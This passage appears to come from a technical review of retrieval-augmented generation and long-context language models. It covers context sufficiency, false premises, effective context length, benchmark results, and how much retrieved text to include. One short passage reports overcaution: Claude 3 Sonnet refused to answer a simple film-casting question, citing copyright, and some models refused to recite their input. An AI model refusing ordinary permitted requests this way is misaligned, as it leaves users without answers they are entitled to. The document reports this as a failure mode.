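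Among the questions answered in tests, adding the sufficiency label raised the share of correct answers by 2–10%, compared with using confidence alone. The largest gains, of over 10%, were for Gemma 2 27B on HotpotQA at low coverage. On Musique, the same model got only 18% of questions right, and the label didn't improve the results. The smaller model rates the text in chunks of 1,600 tokens and labels the whole text sufficient if any one chunk is, so it can miss an answer that combines facts from different chunks.

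Training the model to abstain was less successful. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with retrieved text, replacing the answers with "I don't know" for 400 questions whose text was insufficient. On Musique, the share of wrong answers rose from 59% to 75%, and abstention fell from 12% to 2%. Training with no "I don't know" examples eliminated abstention, so those examples had some effect, but the other 1,600 still trained the model to answer. The training was small and unstable, so this is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general.

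A retriever's scores are a poor substitute for a sufficiency rating. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) used a statistical threshold on those scores to remove doubtful passages. This improved answers by up to about 6 points on some datasets, but worsened them by 10 to 16 points on two sets of financial questions, where the retriever often ranked the wrong documents highest.

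### Why web agents get the news wrong

Insufficient text also explains many of the errors that chatbots make when they search the live web. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each day, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions in six languages from that day's BBC reports. The chatbots answered 88% of the 2,100 questions correctly on average, and the best reached 96%. In a later one-day test, average accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points when the chatbots had no answer options.

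Three language models classified the 1,497 errors by majority vote:

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found no relevant text, or too little | 38.8% |
| The search found a relevant source with different details | 32.7% |
| The answer had the wrong format | 9.2% |
| The model overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
| The model attached a fact to the wrong person, organization or place | 4.5% |
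| The model misread the right source | 3.3% |
| The model confused dates or used outdated information | 1.8% |
| The model dropped or misapplied a qualifier, such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

Failed searches and differing sources together caused 71.5% of the errors, or 8.5% of all answers. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, made about 43% of the errors, so the breakdown may fit the newer chatbots less well. The classification is also uncertain, since the three models all agreed on only 54.5% of cases.

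Errors are especially hard to notice when sources disagree. A Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, while English-language sources put it at 10–12%. A chatbot that used the English figure gave an answer that its source supported. That source might meet the definition of sufficient context, because it offers a plausible answer. In other cases the source had the wrong scope, such as a figure for crude oil imports when the question was about all imports. A sufficiency rater could catch that error by comparing the exact wording of the question with the text, but it would have no reason to reject the figure for sailors.

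### False premises

Some questions have no correct answer because they assume something false. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions about US and Canadian news and added the option "insufficient information to answer". One report described the nine people killed in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe as six friends and three mountain guides. The altered question asked who made up the group of six survivors, and one wrong option repeated the description of the dead.

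On 100 such questions per model, accuracy fell sharply:

| Model | Noticed the false premise | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The same models had answered 88–96% of the unaltered questions correctly, and random guessing would score 17%. Claude often identified the false premise in its reasoning but still chose a wrong option. Grok answered correctly more often than it identified a problem, which Suzgun and colleagues attribute to strong retrieval. It may also have chosen "insufficient information" because no source matched the question. The researchers designed these questions to mislead, so the scores do not measure how often the chatbots fail in ordinary use.

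More reasoning and more checking do not reliably stop models from accepting false premises. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* found that models with reasoning switched on failed to challenge 37–70% of false claims when the questions assumed them most strongly. Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks each claim against retrieved text and returns an apology if it cannot verify the answer (*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*). The system still tended to accept false premises, so they recommend checking whether a question is answerable before searching.

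Xie and colleagues found that models correctly abstained less often when they could search. The average fell most on questions with false premises, from 70% to 61%. It fell from 65% to 60% on questions with unknown answers, and from 28% to 22% on questions with missing information, which were by far the hardest. For example, when someone asks for the capital of Georgia, a search can return a good source for Tbilisi or for Atlanta, but it cannot show which Georgia the user meant.

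A system that looks harder for false premises will also reject true ones. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to check premises about people, places and other subjects from Wikidata. With web search, it rejected 94% of the false premises but also 24% of the true ones. On premises from questions about cancer, it rejected 96% of the false ones and 69% of the true ones.

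Whether such checks are worthwhile depends on how common false premises are. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen found them in about 13 of 100 real questions that people had asked chatbots. Suppose 1,000 questions each have one premise, and 130 of those premises are false. At the rates for the Wikidata premises, the check would catch 122 of the false ones and wrongly reject 206 of the 870 true ones, so most of its objections would be mistaken. When the researchers weighted their results by the 13% rate, simply answering the question scored better overall than any method that looked for false premises. Checking could be worthwhile in medicine or law, where false premises may be more common and accepting them can do more harm.

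## How much of its context window a model can use

Text that settles a question helps only if the model can use it at the length supplied.

### Why windows are limited

Language models relate the tokens in their input through a mechanism called attention. In each layer of the network, the model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process token i, it compares the query qᵢ with the key kⱼ of every token j up to and including i, and turns the results into weights:

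wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Here d is the number of entries in each vector, and the sum runs over tokens 1 to i. The model then multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. This allows a pronoun late in a text to draw on a name from many pages earlier.

An input of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2 comparisons, so ten times as much text needs about a hundred times as many. Memory use also grows, though only in proportion to length, because the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens instead of recomputing them for each new one. Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each layer stores 1,024 numbers for a token's key and 1,024 for its value, at two bytes per number. This comes to about 328 kilobytes per token:

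| Input (tokens) | Comparisons each time attention runs | Stored keys and values |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 million | 3.3 GB |
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 33 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 328 GB |

The last figure is about four times the memory of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

Developers have found ways to reduce the computation and memory that long inputs require. Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, list several, including sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and grouped-query attention, which stores fewer keys and values by letting several sets of queries share them. Long inputs no longer necessarily cost more per token. According to Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, a request of 900,000 tokens has the same price per token as one of 9,000. With Claude Opus 4.6,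 the long input costs $4.50 and the short one 4.5 cents.

Suitable training text is also scarce. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) notes that training collections rarely contain long-range dependencies, where predicting the next token requires something from much earlier in the text. Joining a thousand unrelated web pages makes a long input, but the earlier pages don't help the model predict the text of the current one.

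Long inputs can also dilute attention. Attention weights always add up to 1, so every irrelevant token takes a small share away from the relevant ones. Suppose the score in the exponent is 10 points higher for one relevant token than for all the others. Among 1,000 other tokens, the relevant one gets 96% of the weight, but among a million it gets only 2%. A gap of 17 points would restore the 96%, so a model can overcome dilution if training produces a large enough gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant tokens.

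### How much current models accept

Tran and Saparov (2026), in *GraphNIAH*, trace the growth of context windows from 2,048 tokens for GPT-3 to 1 million for DeepSeek-V4. OpenAI lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra, with at most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 has a window of 1 million tokens and can write up to 128,000. Qin and colleagues give 1 million for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

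The same model can have different context windows in different products. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of 1 million tokens for chats with Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but 500,000 for Opus 4.6, though that model accepts 1 million on Anthropic's developer platform. Older models have 200,000.

Agents can fill even the largest windows during a long task. They have usually replaced the earlier text with a summary, which can leave out details that matter later. In Codex, OpenAI now lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes and search its earlier windows. The agent then has to retrieve the right information from its own history.

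The size of a model's context window is only a limit on how much text it accepts. The model's usable context is the longest input on which it performs a given task about as well as it does on short input. This length varies by task, so a model can have a usable context of a million tokens for finding a sentence but a far shorter one for counting the sentences that mention a person.

### From finding a string to using it

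The classic test of how well a model uses long input is the needle in a haystack, from 2023. The tester hides one sentence in a large amount of unrelated text and asks the model a question that the sentence answers. Models soon became good at this, partly because the hidden sentence stands out from its surroundings and often shares words with the question.

*Lost in the Middle* (2023), by Liu, Lin and colleagues, showed that models of the time used information best when it was at the beginning or end of the input and worst when it was in the middle. The finding led many developers to put the most important passages first or last, but the models tested are now more than three years old.

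RULER, a set of 13 tasks from 2024, tests more than whether a model can find one sentence in a long text. In some tasks, the model must find several hidden facts. In another, it must follow a chain of statements such as "x1 = 100" and "x2 = x1", scattered through the text, to find which variables equal 100. Other tasks require it to compute totals over the whole input or answer questions from a mixture of relevant and irrelevant documents. Qin and colleagues summarize the main result as showing that, for most models, the effective context length was rarely more than half the length the developer claimed.

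NoLiMa, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether a model can find a sentence in a long text when the question shares no key words with it. For example, the text might say that Kalai studied at Carnegie Mellon, while the question asks who has lived in Pittsburgh. To find the sentence, the model has to connect the university with the city. Keyword search fails on such questions because it has no matching words to find.

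*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced RULER's aggregation tasks with OOLONG because it found that leading models already scored close to the maximum on them. In OOLONG, a model has to interpret many separate records and then count or compare them.

### When a model finds the text but still fails

A model can fail on long input because it doesn't find the relevant text, or because it finds the text but reasons less well. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to separate these causes. They split short problems into evidence and a question, and put filler between the two. The evidence was always in one piece at the beginning, where models find it most easily. In one task, the evidence gave the values of 50 variables and the question asked for the sum of three of them. The other tasks used school mathematics,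 multiple-choice exam questions and programming problems.

To check whether a model could find the evidence, the researchers asked it in a separate run to recite the evidence and the question word for word. A single difference counted as a failure. With essays by the programmer Paul Graham as filler, the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model with a 128,000-token window, were:

| Task | Correct, no filler | Correct, 30,000 tokens | Recited exactly, no filler | Recited exactly, 30,000 tokens |
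|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of variables | 96.0% | 11.0% | 100.0% | 83.0% |
| School mathematics | 87.8% | 75.5% | 99.1% | 89.0% |
| Multiple choice | 63.2% | 39.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 9.7% | 100.0% | 89.2% |

The result is clearest on the multiple-choice questions. At 30,000 tokens, the model recited 970 of 1,000 problems exactly, as many as it did without filler, but its accuracy fell by 24.2 percentage points. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model lost almost two thirds of its advantage over chance.

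Recitation also became less reliable on the other tasks, so failures to find the text may explain part of the loss of accuracy. In school mathematics, recitation fell almost as much as accuracy. The results for the sums are more convincing at shorter lengths, because with 7,500 tokens accuracy had already dropped by 59 points and recitation by only 8.

Even perfect recitation shows only that the model could find the evidence when told to copy it, not that it did so while answering. On the multiple-choice questions, the model was asked for only the number of the correct option, so it had no chance to write out the relevant facts first.

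### Is it the length or the distraction?

Essays can distract a model, so Du and colleagues repeated the experiment with blank space as filler. They also masked the filler, which means that they blocked the model's attention to it. The model then processed only the evidence and the question, but their positions were still thousands of tokens apart. In another version, they put the blank space before the evidence, so that the evidence and the question were next to each other. With 30,000 tokens of filler, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

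| Task | Essays | Blank space | Masked filler | Blank space before the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of variables | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 | −20.0 |
| School mathematics | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 | −7.1 |
| Multiple choice | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 | −19.4 |
| Programming | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 | −18.3 |

Distraction clearly matters for the sums, where essays hurt performance far more than blank space did. For the multiple-choice questions, neither the type of filler nor its position made much difference.

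Du and colleagues conclude that length alone harms performance. The masked version rules out distraction and diluted attention because the filler received no attention weight. The evidence was still far from the question, which supports the explanation that models get too little practice with long distances in training. Placing the evidence next to the question removed that distance, but the model still had to process 30,000 blank tokens. No version removed both, so "length alone" may refer to two separate problems, long distances and large numbers of tokens.

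### Larger models lost less

The strongest evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, both small models. Du and colleagues also tested three commercial models with blank space between the evidence and the question. With 30,000 tokens of filler, their accuracy changed as follows, again in percentage points:

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of variables | 0.0 | 0.0 | −4.8 |
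| School mathematics | −7.0 | +6.2 | −6.0 |
| Multiple choice | −1.0 | −3.9 | −67.6 |
| Programming | −3.1 | −1.8 | −4.8 |

No loss exceeded 7 points except Claude's on multiple choice, and Gemini improved in mathematics. The researchers did not run the recitation test on these models, partly because the models sometimes refused to recite long inputs. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the small losses occurred despite perfect retrieval.

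The Claude results need particular caution. The published scores for sums and programming are identical at every length, starting from 90.2% without filler, which suggests a copying error. The programming test has 164 problems, and 148 correct answers would give 90.2%. All the other models' scores on the sums are whole percentages, so the duplicated scores probably belong to programming. If so, Claude's true results on the sums are missing. The paper also gives the model's name as Claude 3.5 in one place and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in another.

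Claude's drop of 67.6 points on multiple choice would leave it at 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had merely become worse at reasoning should not score below chance. Refusals or answers in the wrong format are more likely explanations, so this figure is poor evidence that long input damaged the model's reasoning.

Newer models can still lose accuracy when a problem comes with irrelevant text. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested four models on hard mathematics problems, presented either alone or with additional material, such as a long irrelevant text. The extra material lowered accuracy by 9% for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, 12% for Qwen3.5-27B and 15% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The models also wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on average for the same problems. Long input may cause some errors by shortening the reasoning, although the shorter reasoning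 and the errors could also have a common cause.

### Reciting the evidence first

If length causes errors, shortening the input should help. Du and colleagues proposed doing this in two steps:

1. The model reads the long input and copies out the passages that are relevant to the question.
2. The model answers from a new prompt that contains only those passages and the question.

One RULER question asks what type of film *500 Years Later* and *Manson* both are. The model first copies the document about each film, then reads only those two documents and answers that they are documentaries.

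With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this method raised Mistral-7B's score in school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained much less on RULER. On questions that may require several documents, its score rose from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens, the largest improvement at any length, and from 63.2% to 65.4% at 128,000 tokens. On easier questions, the method made no difference at 128,000 tokens.

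GPT-4o also gained 2 points on the harder questions when the input had only 4,000 tokens, so part of the benefit may come from removing irrelevant documents or from processing the relevant ones a second time, rather than from shortening a very long input.

The method works only if the first step finds every passage needed for the answer. If the model fails to copy one, the second prompt will lack it, and the model may answer confidently from incomplete text. The model also has to process the full input once, so the method does not avoid the computation that a long prompt requires.

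### Near-perfect recall at a million tokens

MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) is a harder version of the needle test. *TrajLong* (2026) describes it as a task in which a model has to find and reproduce one particular response in a long conversation that contains repeated, similar requests. For example, a user might ask for a poem about libraries eight times, receive eight different poems, and then ask the model to reproduce the fifth. Matching the word "libraries" would find all eight, so the model also has to keep track of their order.

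OpenAI reports these scores for the version with eight such passages:

| Input (tokens) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | 96.3% |

In the longest range, scores went from 26.2 points below perfect to 3.7 points below. GPT-6 Astra can therefore use almost its entire context window when finding and copying a passage.

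In May 2026, Huang and colleagues published results for 26 models at context lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. On the MRCR benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 85% over lengths up to 128,000 tokens, but 50% over the full range. Across all the abilities they tested, including answering questions, understanding code and remembering conversations, extending the range to 1 million tokens lowered the models' overall scores by an average of 24.3%. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 8.5% and GLM-4.7's by 60.5%.

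Some of these losses came from truncated inputs rather than poor use of the window. When an input was too long for a model, the researchers cut out the middle, which could remove the answer. Models with smaller windows were therefore bound to do worse at the longest lengths.

MRCR is also a limited test of factual accuracy because the correct output appears word for word in the input. Many real questions require a model to combine facts from different passages.

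### Linking facts across a long input

Tran and Saparov tested this with citations between real scientific papers published from April 2026 onwards, too late for the tested models to have learned them in training. The input described the papers and their references, mixed with up to 200,000 tokens of other text. In one task, the model had to decide whether a chain of citations connected two papers. In others, it had to pick the connected paper from a list or count all the reachable papers.

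Accuracy fell as the chains grew longer. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 83–87% across the tasks with chains of up to 16 papers, but 59% with 32. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 75% with 8 papers to 54% with 32. On yes-or-no questions about chains of 16 or more, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models did no better than guessing. They almost always answered "no", meaning that no connection existed, even when the input contained every link.

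Another experiment suggests that some models stop searching too early. GPT-5.6 Luna was right 68% of the time when choosing from a list that always contained a connected paper. When the researchers added an option saying that none of the papers was connected, which was never correct, its accuracy fell to 14%. It chose that option in 85 of 100 cases and generated about half as much text. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy stayed at 97%.

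Adding more filler had a much weaker effect. As the input grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna stayed at 38–44% and Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%. Neither change was statistically significant, but with at most 100 questions per setting, the test could easily miss a real loss of several points. The shortest inputs were 200,000 tokens long, so the results do not show how well the models follow the same chains without filler.

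*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) likewise found that several leading models did well on basic tasks with inputs of about 128,000 tokens, but that their scores fell sharply as the tasks became harder at the same length.

### Keeping track of changes

In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) distinguish recall from two other uses of long input. State tracking means working out the current situation after many changes, such as which cup hides a ball after thousands of swaps. Pattern learning means predicting something new from many examples, such as a chess player's next move from a record of earlier games.

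At 512,000 tokens, leading models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 scored nearly perfectly on recall. But on three of the state-tracking tasks, which involved cups, piles of coins and a list of market orders, they often did no better than simple strategies such as guessing. Factual questions can also require state tracking. To say who currently holds a post, a model may have to follow a long series of appointments, resignations and corrections, and missing one entry makes the answer wrong.

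Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code. A short program could track the cups perfectly, so an agent that can run code need not fail at this task. Programs are less useful when the changes are described in ordinary prose, because the model first has to read each change correctly.

Longer inputs in the state-tracking tasks also contained more changes to track, so a falling score may reflect a harder problem rather than length itself. Pattern learning is more informative because a longer input supplies more examples, which should make prediction easier. Some models improved at moderate lengths, but most declined at longer ones. This is good evidence that length itself causes problems, at least for the open-weight models tested at several lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens.

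Letting models write 16,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 8,000 sometimes improved performance, but performance levelled off after that and the problem remained. One Qwen model listed the swaps one by one and hit the token limit before finishing.

### Where the evidence lies

Qin and colleagues looked for the features that make long inputs difficult, using 6,550 questions about naturally occurring texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. If L is the length of the input and S is the number of tokens of evidence in it, they define

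scope = S/L

dispersion = G/(L − S)

where G is the number of irrelevant tokens between the first and last pieces of evidence. Suppose a 100,000-token report contains two relevant passages of 500 tokens each. The scope is 1%. If 9,900 tokens separate the passages, the dispersion is 9,900/99,000, or 10%. If the passages are at opposite ends of the report, it is 100%. The researchers also measured reasoning depth, the largest number of steps that must happen one after another. Finding the release years of two films and comparing them has a depth of two, because the model can look up the years in either order.

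Four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, generally scored lower when scope, dispersion or depth was higher. Doubling the depth was associated with about the same drop in score as doubling the length. Longer inputs also lowered scores more when the evidence was more dispersed. Within the same task, moving from a fairly short to a fairly long input lowered the predicted score by 1.1 points when dispersion was low and by 2.0 points when it was high.

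Qin and colleagues call the loss with scattered evidence sharp, but 2 points is small compared with the losses of Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison covers only the middle half of the lengths in each task, and the shortest inputs had 32,000 tokens, so it may miss losses that begin at shorter lengths. It also uses different questions at different lengths, so other differences between the questions could contribute to the measured loss.

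These tests of reasoning did not include GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether its near-perfect recall extends to long chains of facts. Many other models answer even ordinary questions about documents less accurately as the text gets longer. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), all 26 models tested at both lengths were less accurate at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, with a median loss of 10.4 percentage points. With more text in the prompt, models also more often invented answers about things the documents never mentioned.

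## How much retrieved text to include

The designer of a retrieval system has to decide how many passages to put in the prompt. Each extra passage makes it more likely that the prompt contains the answer, but it can also make the model less likely to use that answer. The passages have to fit a token budget, which depends on the context window and on how much the designer wants to spend. If the budget is 8,192 tokens and the instructions and answer take up 1,500 of them, 13 passages of 512 tokens will fit.

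### A formula for the trade-off

With k passages in the prompt, the expected accuracy is

r(k)u(k) + (1 − r(k))g(k)

All three terms are probabilities:

- r(k) is the probability that the passages together contain enough information to answer the question.
- u(k) is the probability that the model answers correctly when they do.
- g(k) is the probability that it answers correctly when they do not, for example from memory or by guessing.

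As k grows, r(k) usually rises and u(k) usually falls. With invented numbers and g set to zero, the result might be:

| Passages | r | u | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.644 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.723 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.651 |

Going from 5 to 20 passages raises r by 21% and lowers u by 8%, so accuracy rises. Going from 20 to 100 raises r by only 9% and lowers u by 18%, so accuracy falls.

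Adding text helps less when the model can answer more questions from memory. If g is 0.3 at every length, the three accuracies become 0.734, 0.768 and 0.672. The advantage of 20 passages over 5 shrinks from about 8 points to 3, because the model would have answered some of the extra questions correctly without the added passages.

### Experiments with more and more passages

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, tested this trade-off on Natural Questions with two retrievers and four models (Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Gemini 1.5 Pro). The first 40 passages included a relevant one for 90% of the questions with e5, an embedding retriever, and for 73% with BM25. As the researchers added passages from e5, the accuracy of all four models rose at first, then levelled off or fell sharply. With passages from BM25, accuracy generally kept rising or fell only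 slightly.

The formula partly explains why the better retriever led to the steeper decline. If e5 usually ranks the answer near the top, later passages add little to r but can still lower u. BM25 more often ranks the answer further down, so extra passages keep raising r.

A larger experiment covered 20 models and prompts of 2,000 to 125,000 tokens. Leng, Havens and colleagues (2024), in *Long Context RAG Performance of Large Language Models*, used Natural Questions, questions about financial reports (FinanceBench) and questions about the software of Databricks, the company where they worked. Average accuracy peaked at very different lengths:

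| Model | 4,000 tokens | Highest score | 125,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 74.7% | 83.1% at 64,000 | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 67.1% | 76.9% at 64,000 and 96,000 | 76.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.4% | 74.8% at 32,000 | 70.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.0% | 63.6% at 96,000 | 62.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 59.1% | 62.3% at 16,000 | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.7% | 54.7% at 4,000 | 15.0% |

The paper lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the models that improved consistently up to 100,000 tokens, but the model's average score peaked at 32,000 tokens. Its score then fell by only about 4 points, while Llama 3.1 405B's fell by almost 20 after its peak.

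The best number of passages also depends on the collection. Leng and colleagues measured recall, which shows how much of the relevant text the search has found:

| Passages | Natural Questions | Databricks | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% | 54.7% | 9.7% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 85.6% | 28.7% |
| 13 | 100% | 90.6% | 49.3% |
| 61 | 100% | 97.8% | 76.4% |
| 189 | 100% | 99.3% | 91.6% |

Including more than the first 13 passages can't improve answers on Natural Questions and may make them worse. But on FinanceBench, stopping at 13 would miss about half of the relevant text.

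If we assume that g is zero and that the three datasets count equally, dividing each model's accuracy by the average recall gives a rough estimate of u. As the retrieved text grows from 4,000 to 125,000 tokens, recall rises from 0.71 to 0.97, while u falls from 0.94 to 0.79 for GPT-4o and from 0.83 to 0.44 for Llama 3.1 405B. The gain in recall outweighed the fall in u for GPT-4o but not for Llama, so GPT-4o's accuracy rose and Llama's fell.

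Some failures had little to do with irrelevant passages. As prompts got longer, Claude 3 Sonnet refused more often to answer, citing copyright. When asked who plays Captain Phasma in a *Star Wars* film, it replied that it could not quote extensively from copyrighted works. DBRX, an open-weight model, often summarized the passages instead of answering. Developers can fix such faults with further training, so the number of passages at which the 2024 models performed best is a poor guide to how many a current model can use.

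The newest comparable study, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, varied the number of passages from 4 to 200. Each question requires two to four facts from different news articles. Ten passages of 256 tokens contained at least one of the necessary facts for 82% of the questions, but all the necessary facts for only 19%. For questions like these, r is so low that a designer has good reason to include many more passages, even if u falls.

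GPT-5 nevertheless answered 60% of the questions correctly with ten passages. If r was 0.19, then g must have been about 0.5 even if u was 1. This estimate is rough because the 60% comes from a sample of 50 questions. The model may have supplied missing facts from memory, guessed, or used passages that contained the facts in a form the labels did not cover. In the first two cases, the retrieved text did not fully support its correct answers.

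Questions that require an inference can make retrieval especially inefficient. In another of the study's tests, a long text mentions that a character is vegan, and the question asks who cannot eat brandade, a fish dish. To be sure of including the evidence for such questions, the retriever had to return about 1,900 characters from a text of 10,000, and over 202,000, or about a fifth, from a text of a million.

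### Why near misses do more harm than random text

A distractor is a passage that does not help answer the question and may mislead the model. If a prompt contains the catalogue entry for Adam Kalai's dissertation and someone asks for its year, a page about ocean tides is unlikely to contain anything that looks like the answer. But an entry for another person called Kalai has the right surname and a year in the right place, so the model must use the first name to tell the two entries apart. The resemblance that led the retriever to select this entry also makes its year a plausible continuation of the answer.

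To measure the harm, Jin and colleagues gave three models one passage with the answer and a growing number of passages without it. This keeps r at 1, so any loss of accuracy is a fall in u. The extra passages were retrieved with e5, BM25 or Contriever, or selected at random. Accuracy generally fell as their number grew, and passages from stronger retrievers lowered it more. Gemini 1.5 Pro handled random passages well, but not passages that seemed relevant and lacked the answer.

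A single passage that is related to the question but lacks the answer can make a model less accurate. In *The Power of Noise* (2024), adding one such passage to the one with the answer lowered accuracy by up to 24 percentage points, and adding more lowered it by over 38 points in some cases. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) changed one document in sets that had been sufficient to answer the question. Accuracy clearly dropped when the new version omitted the answer, contradicted it or was deliberately misleading.

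These results don't justify using a weaker retriever, because the controlled experiment always supplied the answer, whereas in practice the retriever has to find it. A strong retriever with a short list can combine a high r with few near misses.

Researchers disagree about whether random text is harmless. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) cites earlier work in which random passages did not make answers worse, and *MUDDLE* (2026) notes that some off-topic documents have even helped. But when Du and colleagues used off-topic essays as filler, small models became much less accurate at adding up variables. Yeh and Li found that a random document made Gemma 3 27B abstain more often than a related one did. The effect of random text seems to depend on the model, the task and whether abstentions count as errors.

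Studies also define distractors differently. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) used model-written distractors that were on topic but could not imply a different answer. *Sieve and Sage* included documents that contradicted the answer. A model that changes its answer after reading a contradiction may be weighing the evidence reasonably, so the two kinds of test measure different weaknesses. Some passages that researchers label irrelevant also contain the answer, which would make near-miss passages look less harmful than they are.

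It is also unclear how well reasoning protects a model from irrelevant text. Leng and colleagues suggested that o1 did well because its extra reasoning kept irrelevant documents from misleading it, but *Lost in the Noise* reports that reasoning models still fail when the context contains distractors.

Training can reduce the harm. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions with retrieved passages, including near misses, and the models' accuracy then changed less as the number of passages grew. Training the models to identify the relevant passages before answering improved results further. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* instead proposes a retriever that learns to account for distraction.

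### Retrieval or whole documents

If the documents fit into the context window, a system can skip retrieval and include them in full. This makes r as high as the documents allow, but it also lengthens the prompt and probably lowers u.

Whether retrieved passages or whole documents work better has changed with the models. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (Laitenberger, Manning and Liu, 2025) describes an early study in which Llama 2 70B with retrieval and a 4,000-token window matched a version that read the full document in a 16,000-token window. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that whole documents produced better answers on several tests but required far more tokens. They proposed giving the model retrieved passages first, then the whole document only if the model responds that the question can't be answered from the passages. This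 saves money on easy questions, but a model that answers confidently from insufficient passages never receives the whole document.

LaRA, a 2025 benchmark, concluded that whether retrieval or a long context works better depends on the model, the task and the length of the text. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026), as its title indicates, has the model choose between the two before any search.

Experiments by Laitenberger and colleagues suggest that the length of the source text matters a great deal. On texts of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, GPT-4o did best with the whole document, scoring 91.2%. Books averaging 184,000 tokens did not fit into its context window. For these, retrieval reached 93.1% with 30,000 tokens of passages, and adding more text did not improve the score. The two percentages come from different tests, so the higher one does not mean that books are easier.

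*The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the approaches on 162 safety questions about a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm. One system supplied all three machines' manuals with every question, about 248,000 tokens in total. Another retrieved about 8,400 tokens by embedding search. Averaged over two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and nano, accuracy was 73.1% with the whole manuals, 65.4% with embedding search and about 61% with keyword search.

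In 52 of the 324 comparisons, the model answered correctly only with the whole manuals, and in 27 it did so only with retrieval. The grading sometimes marked a model wrong for correctly replying that the manuals did not contain the answer.

Models also did better with whole documents in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*. With ten passages retrieved from a collection of 609 news articles, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered 60%, 48% and 44% of the questions correctly. They answered 86%, 82% and 78% correctly when given every article that contained a necessary fact, mixed with 20 others. The right articles were guaranteed to be included, while the retriever had to find the right passages, so the difference mostly measures the accuracy lost in searching. Even with 200 passages, which were about as long in total as the whole articles, all three models scored lower than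 they did with the articles.

A fairer test in the same study gave both approaches the same 11 research papers. Each question identified its paper only by an author's surname or a few words of the title, which a passage from the middle of the paper may not contain. All five leading models scored 0.05 to 0.13 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, with whole papers than with retrieval. The test had only 38 answerable questions and retrieved only three paragraphs for each, so it is weak evidence against retrieval in general. Presenting the retrieved paragraphs with their paper's title and abstract, a simple change, raised the scores of four of the five models.

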